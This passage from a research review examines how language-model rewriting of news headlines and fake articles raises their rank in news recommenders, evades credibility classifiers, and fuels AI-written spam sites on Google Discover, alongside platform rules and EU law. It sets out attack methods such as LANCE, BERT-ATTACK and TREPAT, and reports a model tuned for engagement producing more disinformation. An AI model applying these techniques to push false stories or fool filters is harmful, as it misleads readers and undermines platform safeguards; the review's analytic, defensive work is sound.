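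Chen and colleagues told the attacking models to preserve facts and certainty, but they didn't screen the resulting headlines before using them in the main evaluation. This is reasonable for a security test, because a real attacker might not care about accuracy. However, an unknown part of the measured rank gains may come from headlines that changed the story. If they had screened these headlines too and reported the gains separately for those that passed, the results would show how much an attacker gains without distorting anything.

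### Whether tuning for attention makes text less accurate

Training a model to win attention could make it more likely to invent things, even when it is told to be truthful. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested this with social media posts about CNN and Daily Mail articles. A language model wrote two posts about each article, and 20 readers simulated by GPT-4o mini chose the one they preferred. El and Zou then trained the model on the winning posts. In a second version, the model also learned to predict the readers' comments. GPT-4o checked posts about 1,024 other articles for disinformation.

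| Model | Before training | Trained on winning posts | Also trained on comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1.66% | 3.97% | 4.79% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 7.78% | 6.64% | 5.53% |

Disinformation nearly tripled for Qwen, from about 17 posts to 49, which the abstract reports as a 188.6% increase. The abstract doesn't mention that disinformation fell for Llama, from about 80 posts to 57, although both models became more popular with the simulated readers. One trained model inflated the number of deaths in an article.

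The closest available comparison, which also uses Llama 3.1-8B, gives no sign that training LANCE's reflector makes its text less truthful. But the match isn't very close, because LANCE learns from a recommender's rankings instead of readers' choices and rewrites headlines and abstracts instead of composing posts.

### Truth decay: the experiment

Hu, Sheng and colleagues (2025) provide the main evidence on the second harm, false articles outranking true ones, in *LLM-Generated Fake News Induces Truth Decay in News Ecosystem*. They use "truth decay" to mean that real news loses its ranking advantage over fake news as machine-written articles enter a recommender.

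The Microsoft News data has no truth labels, so Hu and colleagues built a dataset from GossipCop, a collection of fact-checked celebrity news and the Twitter activity around it. It has 14,248 real and 4,592 fake articles. A tweet, retweet or comment counts as a click, and the experiment uses 46,910 of these from 5,000 users. Hu and colleagues trained two recommenders, LSTUR and NRMS, both with a frozen BERT text encoder.

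GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 then produced three versions of every fake article: a paraphrase, a rewrite meant to be more convincing, and a new article based on the original's title and some of its content. They only paraphrased the real articles, because freer rewriting could have made them untrue. In a sample of 400, three annotators checked whether the machine version described the same event as the original. All the paraphrases and rewrites passed, as did 90% to 92% of the new articles. This check could miss a version that made a stronger claim about the same event.

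The first phase used no machine-generated text. Each candidate list held ten real and ten fake articles, and real news ranked higher. Here, nDCG@5 measures each type's share of the first five places, with higher places weighted more, so the two scores add up to 100. Real news scored 54.4 and fake news 45.6 on LSTUR, and the scores on NRMS were 53.7 and 46.3. Without the weights, real news held 56.6% of the first five places on LSTUR, or about 2.8 of the five, compared with 2.5 expected from a random order.

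Hu and colleagues call this a natural defence against fake news, but there may be a simpler explanation. Real articles outnumbered fake ones three to one, so users probably shared real articles more often. If they did, a recommender trained on lists with equal numbers of each would learn to favour whatever real articles have in common, without assessing whether an article is true.

### Machine text among the candidates

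In the next phase, Hu and colleagues expanded the candidate list from 20 to 40 articles by adding the machine version of each one, without retraining the recommenders. The table gives the share of the first five places held by real news, whether written by people or machines.

| Machine text in the list | LSTUR | NRMS |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.6% | 56.0% |
| Llama 3.1, fake news paraphrased | 53.2% | 52.3% |
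| Llama 3.1, fake news made more convincing | 49.8% | 49.9% |
| Llama 3.1, new fake articles | 53.2% | 52.1% |
| GPT-4o mini, fake news paraphrased | 53.9% | 53.2% |
| GPT-4o mini, fake news made more convincing | 52.6% | 51.0% |
| GPT-4o mini, new fake articles | 55.2% | 55.8% |

The share of real news in the first five places fell in all twelve cases. The largest drop, on LSTUR with Llama's convincing rewrites, was about seven percentage points, or a third of an article. Fake news ended up with a larger share than real news in only two cases, both by less than a percentage point.

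Fake news also had an unfair advantage in most rows, because Hu and colleagues gave it a stronger rewrite than real news. The loss was 2.7 to 3.8 points in the paraphrase rows, which are the fair comparison.

Part of even that loss may come from the longer list. In the first phase, real news held 57.9% of the first ten places on LSTUR but 56.6% of the first five, so its advantage shrank towards the top. The first five of 40 is a smaller fraction of the list than the first five of 20, and if the trend continued, the real share would fall by about another point even without machine text. A control list with every human article entered twice would have shown whether list length contributed to the loss. The smallest loss in the table, 0.2 points for GPT-4o mini's new articles on NRMS, could easily be due to list length alone.

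Fake articles rewritten to be more convincing held 25.8% to 27.0% of the top five places, compared with 21.7% to 23.4% for their human-written originals. The rewrites did better with both language models and on both recommenders, without any feedback from the recommenders. The same false text can therefore gain places on two recommender architectures, though these two shared a text encoder and training data. Fake articles newly written by the language models did worse than the human-written fakes in all four comparisons.

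Plain rewriting did worse in the LANCE experiments, but Hu and colleagues used longer passages and ranked both versions in one list, as in the product tests of source bias.

Machine paraphrases of real articles also held more of the top places than the human-written originals in all twelve cases. A publisher that reports accurately and writes its own copy would be at a disadvantage against machine paraphrases of both real and fake news.

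### Machine text in histories and training data

Hu and colleagues next replaced a growing share of the articles in users' reading histories with machine versions. Real news's advantage usually stayed below its original level, but adding more machine text didn't always shrink it further. It stayed about the same with paraphrases and kept shrinking with convincing rewrites and new articles written by Llama. When GPT-4o mini wrote them, the advantage held steady with the convincing rewrites and recovered slightly with the new articles.

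In the last phase, the training data also included machine-generated text. Paraphrasing again had a stable effect. With convincing rewrites, real news's advantage over fake news shrank considerably as the share of machine-generated text rose, and sometimes reversed. With new articles, fake news eventually overtook real news. The paper gives these results in charts, without exact numbers.

In the truth decay experiment, the experimenters set the share of machine text, whereas in the simulated feedback loop for product recommenders, the share depended on simulated users' choices. The truth decay experiment therefore estimates the effects of a given share of machine text but does not show whether a platform would reach it.

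Hu and colleagues attribute truth decay to familiarity. Among human-written articles, real news was more predictable to a language model than fake news. Among machine-written articles, fake news was more predictable, and the new articles were the most predictable. This explanation fits the last phase, where new articles did the most damage, but not the candidate phase, where the convincing rewrites did more damage than the more predictable new articles. Experiments on search models also found little or no link between predictability and rank.

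On both recommenders, real news ranks above fake news when people wrote all the articles. This advantage shrinks when machine-written versions are added to the candidates, and convincing rewrites reduce it the most. These results all come from one set of celebrity news.

Hu and colleagues propose that developers make language models refuse to write fake news, that platforms reduce the preference for machine text and include credibility in the ranking, and that news services label machine text and detect fakes. They tested none of these measures. They acknowledge that their simulation has no moderation and doesn't measure what readers come to believe.

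### Passing the filter and gaining rank

A platform with a credibility filter might remove a false article before ranking it. To reach readers, the article would have to pass the filter and then rank well.

Rewriting an article can fool a credibility filter. In the BODEGA tests, a word-substitution attack called BERT-ATTACK changed the decisions of four hyperpartisan-news classifiers on an average of 90% of articles. It needed about 910 queries per article, far more than a platform would probably allow. The 90% includes changes in both directions, so some of these attacks made credible articles look suspicious.

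Przybyła and colleagues designed TREPAT for a limit of 50 queries. Within that limit, BERT-ATTACK failed on all 400 hyperpartisan news texts against a BERT-based classifier, while a simple version of TREPAT succeeded on 30%. That version still needed the classifier's numerical confidence, which platforms don't normally reveal. Articles in this task are labeled by their source, and the classifiers judge writing style without checking facts, so fooling one isn't the same as passing off a false story as true.

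One text might both pass a filter and gain rank, since TREPAT and LANCE both work by fluent rewording and benefit from changes of style. For journalistic text, TREPAT did best when it prompted the language model for a more informal version, and LANCE's explorer also tries a conversational style. But fake-news detectors tend to flag text written in a tabloid style, so a headline made more dramatic to attract clicks could be more likely to fail the filter.

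The separate success rates don't determine how often one rewrite both gets a false article past a filter and raises its rank. Suppose 30% of false articles can be reworded to pass a filter and 57% can be reworded to gain rank. If the two outcomes were independent, one rewrite would achieve both for about 17% of the articles. That share could be as high as 30% if the same wording served both aims, or zero if the aims conflicted.

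Many false articles may pass a credibility filter without any rewriting. The BERT classifier in the BODEGA tests had an F1 score of 75 out of 100 on hyperpartisan news, so it made plenty of mistakes on unaltered text. A publisher whose false article already passes could focus on raising its rank, provided the rewrite didn't cause the filter to flag it.

No study found as of early December 2026 measures both evasion and rank gain on the same texts. *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems* (Wei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) surveys both kinds of attack, but under separate headings. Hu and colleagues measured the ranks of false articles without applying a filter, and the filters that Przybyła and colleagues tested were not combined with a recommender.

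## What can be observed on live news platforms

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a measurement of how well a text attack transfers between deployed news recommenders. The experiments on news, from TDP-CP by Zhang and colleagues to the defence tests by Chen and colleagues, all used recorded data instead of a live platform. On live platforms, researchers have measured how readers respond to headlines, and journalists have tracked AI-written sites that reached millions of people. These findings make it plausible that wording matters on several platforms at once, but they don't show how any platform's ranking model responded to a rewrite.

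The closest test on commercial systems involved text classifiers. In *TextBugger* (2018), researchers altered film reviews to fool a simple model of their own, and the altered reviews then fooled Microsoft's Azure platform 39.5% of the time. Comments altered in the same way fooled ParallelDots, a commercial toxic-content detector, 54.3% of the time. Attackers can therefore sometimes fool a commercial service by first testing changes on their own model, though raising an article's rank is harder than fooling a classifier.

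### How live systems differ from laboratory models

Live platforms rank articles using more than their text and the reader's history. According to Microsoft's *How MSN ranks content*, algorithms order the MSN feed using various signals, with editorial oversight, and the importance of each signal may vary every time a reader views the feed. A headline can therefore change position between two visits even if its wording has not changed.

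New clicks can increase or cancel the advantage an article first gains from rewritten text. Suppose a rewrite doubles an article's early audience from 10,000 readers to 20,000, and 1.4% of readers click whichever version they see. The article collects 280 clicks instead of 140. A platform that ranks by total clicks will promote it further, while one that ranks by clicks per showing will treat the two versions alike. If the rewrite scores well with the ranking model but only 1% of readers click on it, the platform that ranks by clicks per showing will demote the article.

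A platform that favours the newest articles will soon push a rewritten article down, whatever its wording. But if an article lasts only a day or two, the platform has little time to correct a bad initial score.

A publisher's reputation may matter more than its headlines. MSN demotes articles outside a brand's core subject, according to Microsoft's *Publishing guidelines for MSN Partners*. When Google (2026) updated Discover, the article feed on Android phones and in Google's apps, it said that its systems identify expertise topic by topic. A local news site with a gardening section could count as expert on gardening, while a film review site with one gardening article probably wouldn't. A headline tuned to raise an article's ranking may therefore help the local site's gardening article much more than the film site's.

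Filters can remove an article before its wording affects its rank, a step missing from the truth decay experiment. At an event in Zurich on 4 December 2026, Google showed slides describing an "eligibility gate" for Discover. Schwartz (2026) reports in *Google Discover Combats AI Slop With Search Signals* that Google filters out content that violates its policies or fails a quality check, and that only content it considers safe and trusted is eligible. Rewriting an article doesn't help a site that fails this check for reasons unrelated to wording, and a more sensational headline could make an eligible article fail.

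Services also differ in whether they use human editors. MSN has them, while *Google promises Discover ‘fix’ as more fake AI stories top rankings* (Waugh, 2025) describes Discover as an automated feed without human oversight. A headline guide for the American newspaper group McClatchy suggests that editors can matter a lot. According to the guide, Apple News never features the group's sports articles, whatever the headline formula, and the rival app SmartNews is a better outlet for them. The guide is on a personal page with no clear date, so it is weak evidence. But if it is right, a sports headline tuned on SmartNews would gain nothing in Apple's featured section.

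### Headline experiments with real readers

The best evidence on how readers respond to wording comes from Upworthy, an American website known for clickbait. Its editors commonly had to propose 25 headlines for a story. Upworthy then showed the most promising ones to randomly chosen visitors and counted the clicks. *Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues, 2023) analysed 12,448 of these trials, covering 53,699 headlines, about 205 million showings and 2.8 million clicks.

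They used a standard dictionary to count positive and negative words, and compared headlines for the same story. In a headline of average length (15 words), each negative word raised the click rate by 2.3% and each positive word lowered it by 1.0%. These are relative changes. The average click rate was 1.39%, so one more negative word would bring it to about 1.42%, or 32 extra clicks per 100,000 showings. Two other dictionaries gave similar results.

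Upworthy randomised whole headlines, not single words, so the 2.3% could include the effects of other features that tend to accompany negative words. In one trial, a headline asking readers to imagine being raped at work and silenced by their boss had a click rate of 0.92%. The alternative, which asked people who support the troops to give up 12 minutes, had a rate of 0.21%. These headlines differ in much more than their number of negative words. Robertson and colleagues adjusted for length and complexity, but couldn't adjust for everything an editor changes.

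The effect is too small for a publisher to detect in its own tests. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two headlines, a publisher must show each of them about

n ≈ 16 p(1 − p) / δ²

times, where p is the usual click rate and δ is the difference. With p = 0.0139 and δ = 0.00032, n is about 2.1 million. Upworthy's headlines averaged about 3,800 showings each, so the effect is only visible when thousands of trials are combined. A recommender trained on millions of clicks also combines evidence from many headlines. It could learn a preference that no single publisher would notice, although its clicks come from articles that differ in topic as well as wording.

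Digital Content Next's *Do negative headlines drive news traffic* (2023), from a publishers' trade body, points out that the data are from 2013 to 2015 and asks whether the result still holds. The trials themselves give some reason for doubt, because stories published later had lower click rates. Robertson and colleagues take this as a sign that Upworthy's style worked best when it was new.

Later work has extended the result, but not to other sites. *Negativity and Identity Language Have Additive Effects on Online News Consumption* (Rasmussen, Rathje and colleagues, 2025) analysed 43,932 Upworthy headlines, shown 164 million times in total, and found that negative language and references to group identity have additive effects on consumption. The headlines come from the same archive, so the study doesn't independently confirm that readers elsewhere respond in the same way.

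No ranking model chose which visitors saw which headline in these trials, so the trials measure only how readers responded. If readers of many sites respond the same way, recommenders trained on their clicks could each learn to favour negative wording. That would fit LANCE's greater success with negative rewrites than with positive ones. But a 2.3% difference in clicks is a weak signal for a recommender to learn from.

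### AI-written sites that gained reach

In November 2025, false AI-written stories topped Discover's rankings in the UK. Waugh reports that one about free television licences for people over 60 was visible to 2.95 million people, and another about bus passes to 1.85 million. Malcolm Coles, the consultant who spotted the stories, used the audience-tracking tools Marfeel and Newzdash. Their figures measure how many people could see a story on their phones, not how many clicked on it or believed it. The AI detector Pangram classified the television licence story as fully AI-generated.

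A similar version of that story on another site also reached the top, and dozens of sites carried the bus pass story. Similar text therefore gained reach on Discover from more than one site, but Waugh gives no figures for other services.

People who study these sites describe several methods unrelated to wording. Coles thinks spammers buy lapsed domains to benefit from their earlier standing. Jean-Marc Manach, a journalist at the French technology site Next, adds that they use large images and fast pages, write about whatever is trending, and get early clicks from Facebook groups or paid click farms. Both men also list clickbait headlines, so wording may well contribute, but nobody has measured how much. Google told Waugh that it keeps the vast majority of spam out of Discover and was working on a fix.

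Next has also counted AI-generated news sites, most of them French. Its total rose from over 4,000 earlier in 2025 (Press Gazette, *French journalist who uncovered 4000 fake AI news websites*) to 8,900 that December and almost 15,000 by July 2026. However, a longer search will find more sites even if their true number stays the same.

Very few of the machine-written sites do well on Discover. *Mesurer l'impact des Sites Gen IA* (Krug and Manach, 2025) reports that 251 of the 8,900 sites, or 2.8%, had ever been among the 1,000 sites that Discover recommended most. Machine writing alone evidently doesn't get a site into that group. Those that succeeded had a combined 15.7 million visitors in France in October 2025, about a quarter of the population, according to a panel of 20,000 people run by the audience research company Médiamétrie. Visitors spent an average of 25 seconds on each page, compared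 with 68 seconds on news sites generally.

In 77% of visits, the previous site was a Google site other than Gmail. The panel recorded the order of visits but not the clicks between them, so this figure doesn't separate Discover from ordinary search. It also can't show whether a headline, an image or the topic attracted the reader.

GESTE's *Les sites d'information générés par l'IA poursuivent leur progression* (2026) comes closest to providing evidence from several services. GESTE, an association of French online publishers, worked with Médiamétrie and Next on a new count covering 232 sites that either ranked in Discover's top 1,000 or received recommendations from MSN. These sites had 23 million visitors in April 2026, nearly 40% of the French. The earlier figure was 15.7 million, but that list included only sites that had done well on Discover, so the different selection may explain part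 of the rise. GESTE doesn't report how many sites gained reach on both services. Its members compete with these sites for readers.

Even a large overlap wouldn't show that the effect of wording transfers. A publisher that succeeds on both Discover and MSN may owe this to the topics, images, posting schedule and purchased clicks it uses on both. None of these cases compares two wordings of one article on one site, so we can't attribute the reach to wording. Nobody appears to have published similar audience figures for Apple News.

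Google removed nine large AI-generated sites from Discover in France on the night of 3 November 2026, according to Le Fil IA's *Google déréférence 9 des plus gros sites d’infos générés par IA* (2026). That article is a machine-written summary of a report by Next, published without human review, so it should be read with some caution. The nine sites reportedly accounted for about 2% of the articles Discover served in France. Four of them used the web addresses of the newspapers Ouest-France and 20 Minutes, so the newspapers' reputations may have helped them. In an email to one publisher, Google reportedly alleged mass-produced content and cloaking, which means showing a search engine a different page from the one readers get.

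Google also reported in its Zurich slides that Discover now uses signals from Google Search that target "AI slop", and that complaints and negative reactions from users fell substantially afterwards. The slide that Schwartz reproduces gives no figures. The change would complicate a comparison between the two services, because shared spam signals could now make a site rise or fall on both, even if their ranking models responded quite differently to its wording.

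### What the platforms forbid

Google's *Discover content policies* ban previews that promise details missing from the article. Google may remove the article, and can remove a site from Discover if it repeatedly breaks the rules. Google also rewrote its advice to publishers in February 2026. Search Engine Journal's *Google Revises Discover Guidelines Alongside Core Update* compares the two versions and finds that the new one mentions sensationalism by name and lists clickbait as a separate item. As quoted in Momentic's *Google updates its Get on Discover recommendations*, clickbait includes withholding information that readers need to understand what the content is about. Many of Upworthy's headlines withheld such information, such as "1 Little Girl, 5 Cartoons, And 1 Heartbreaking Answer".

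Google's *What web creators should know about our March 2024 core update* (2024) introduced policies against scaled content abuse, expired domain abuse and site reputation abuse. *Explaining Scaled Content Abuse* (Rijo, 2026) describes scaled content abuse as producing many pages mainly to manipulate search rankings, whether people or AI wrote them. The policy against expired domain abuse was 20 months old when the false television licence story topped Discover, so publishing a rule does not guarantee its enforcement.

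Microsoft is stricter about style. Its guidelines for MSN require headlines to represent the article accurately and ban exaggeration and "excitable punctuation" such as exclamation marks. The example rewrite in the LANCE paper, in which coffee "can save your heart!", would probably break both rules. Microsoft can apply the accuracy rule by comparing the headline with the article, so a false story with a faithful headline would pass it, although the guidelines separately ban false information.

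Microsoft's *MSN AI content policy* prohibits AI-generated content that no person has reviewed, as well as using AI to rephrase published articles under a different name. Partners must guarantee the human review by contract, but a machine-text detector can't show whether it took place before publication. Microsoft asks publishers to disclose when AI has modified a headline but doesn't yet require it.

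Apple requires publishers on Apple News to label AI-generated articles. Publishers don't have to label AI-written headlines if a journalist wrote the article and checked all the information.

| Service | Misleading headlines | Machine-written text |
|---|---|---|
| Google Discover | Preview may not promise what the article lacks | Allowed, unless mass-produced mainly to manipulate rankings |
| MSN | Headline must be accurate, without exaggeration | Allowed after human review; disclosure recommended |
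| Apple News | Publisher is responsible for accuracy | Articles need a label; headlines on journalists' articles don't |

A publisher could tune one accurate headline to a ranking model, have an editor approve it, and apparently break none of these rules. The rules cover misleading readers and flooding the feed, and a rewriting attack as Chen and colleagues define it is supposed to do neither.

### What European law requires

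The EU's Digital Services Act, adopted in 2022, is more directly relevant. Article 27 requires online platforms to explain in their terms the main parameters of their recommender systems, including which criteria matter most and why. Article 34 requires very large platforms and search engines to assess the systemic risks of their services at least once a year, such as risks to public debate, elections and public health. They must consider how intentional manipulation, including automated exploitation of the service, affects these risks. Article 35 requires them to take reasonable and effective measures against the risks they find, which can include testing and adapting their recommender systems.

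It is unclear how far these duties apply to news feeds. Articles 34 and 35 apply only to services that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and that the European Commission has designated. Its first list, in April 2023, included Google Search, Bing and Apple's App Store, but not MSN or Apple News. The Commission did not list Discover separately, so its status depends on whether it counts as part of Google Search. Article 27 covers services that store content for their users and distribute it to the public, and a feed of licensed or indexed articles may not fit that description.

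No decision under the Digital Services Act appears to concern text manipulation of a news ranking. The most relevant case involves video. The European Commission opened proceedings against TikTok in December 2024, after Romania's annulled presidential election, over the risk of coordinated manipulation of its recommender. In November 2025 the Commission opened a case against Google under the Digital Markets Act over whether its site reputation abuse policy unfairly demotes news publishers. A platform can therefore also face legal action over its measures against manipulation.

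The chair of the US Federal Trade Commission wrote to Apple in February 2026 about allegations that Apple News favoured left-wing outlets, according to Bloomberg Law's *Apple CEO Tim Cook Questioned by FTC Chair Over News Curation* (2026). The chair asked Apple to check that its curation matches its terms of service. The letter is not an enforcement action, and it concerns the choice of outlets, not the wording of articles.

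### Transparency doesn't make a ranking robust

Disclosure rules such as Article 27 are based on the idea that people can hold a platform to account if they know how its system is meant to work. Descampe, Massart and colleagues (2021), in *Automated News Recommendation in front of Adversarial Examples*, argue that this knowledge isn't enough. They start from a framework by the journalism scholar Nicholas Diakopoulos, who treats algorithms as human creations and tries to reveal the intentions built into them. On this view, an investigator who reverse-engineers a recommender and finds that it uses the published criteria, with no hidden bias, has largely shown that it is accountable.

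Descampe and colleagues object that an outsider can still make such a system depart from its intended behaviour. They demonstrated this by making small, hard-to-notice changes to news articles, which fooled the kind of classifier a news recommender might use to sort them. They conclude that accountability should include robustness against attempts to mislead the system. In *Can Fake News Detection be Accountable?*, Bogaert, Carbonnelle and colleagues raise the same problem for fake-news detectors.

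Suppose a platform discloses that it ranks articles by how well their text matches a reader's interests, and a publisher finds a phrasing that moves its articles up the rankings of nearly all readers. The disclosure remains accurate, and an auditor who compares it with the system's design will find nothing wrong, but readers no longer get the ranking it describes. To detect the problem, the auditor would have to submit reworded articles and measure how far they move, which is closer to the testing that Article 35 envisages.

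Transparency is still useful despite this argument, because outside researchers need information about a system to test it well. The argument also doesn't establish how large the problem is on real platforms. If attacks transfer well, a platform gains little protection from keeping its model secret, because publishers can practise on another one. Secrecy does protect the platform when attacks transfer badly, and disclosing technical details would then weaken that protection.

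### Where optimisation ends

Platforms want publishers to write attractive headlines. Microsoft's *MSN Partner Hub help & learning* describes the headline as the first and sometimes only chance to catch a reader's attention, and asks for clear, engaging language that doesn't overpromise. Publishers have strong reasons to go further, because they may lose readers to competitors if they ignore what the feed promotes. Waugh cites figures from the analytics company Chartbeat showing that Discover supplied more than two thirds of Google's traffic to the biggest news sites.

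Publishers also object when a platform rewrites their headlines. *Google is experimentally replacing news headlines with AI clickbait nonsense* criticized Google for testing AI-written headlines in Discover next to publications' names, because readers might blame the publications for them. In a reply quoted in *Google won't stop replacing our news headlines with terrible AI*, Google said these were headlines for overviews of a topic covered by several sites, not rewrites of any one article's headline. In either case, some readers decide whether to click based on words the publisher didn't choose.

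Google's policy on scaled content distinguishes acceptable from unacceptable content by its purpose. This makes sense for a site that publishes thousands of empty pages, but purpose is much harder to judge for a single headline. One editor might shorten a headline to help readers and another because a tool predicted a better rank, but the platform and its readers would see the same words.

Effects are easier to check. A headline that misrepresents its article is manipulative whether or not it rises in the ranking, and Google and Microsoft both ban such headlines. For accurate headlines, it matters whether a higher rank reflects readers' interest. Suppose a platform shows two accurate headlines for the same story to random groups of readers, as Upworthy did, and 1.4% of each group clicks. If the ranking model places the second headline thousands of places higher, it is responding to something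 that makes no difference to how often readers click. If 2% of readers click on the second headline instead, its higher rank is better justified, and most editors would consider it a good headline.

In the first case, a platform could fairly complain that the publisher has displaced other articles without offering readers anything better. The publisher could reply that it deceived nobody and that the ranking model is at fault. The publisher has the stronger argument if it has only asked a language model for a clearer headline, because it can't know which phrasings the ranking model overvalues. Its argument is much weaker if it has ranked thousands of practice rewrites to find those phrasings, as LANCE does, even if every headline it publishes is accurate.
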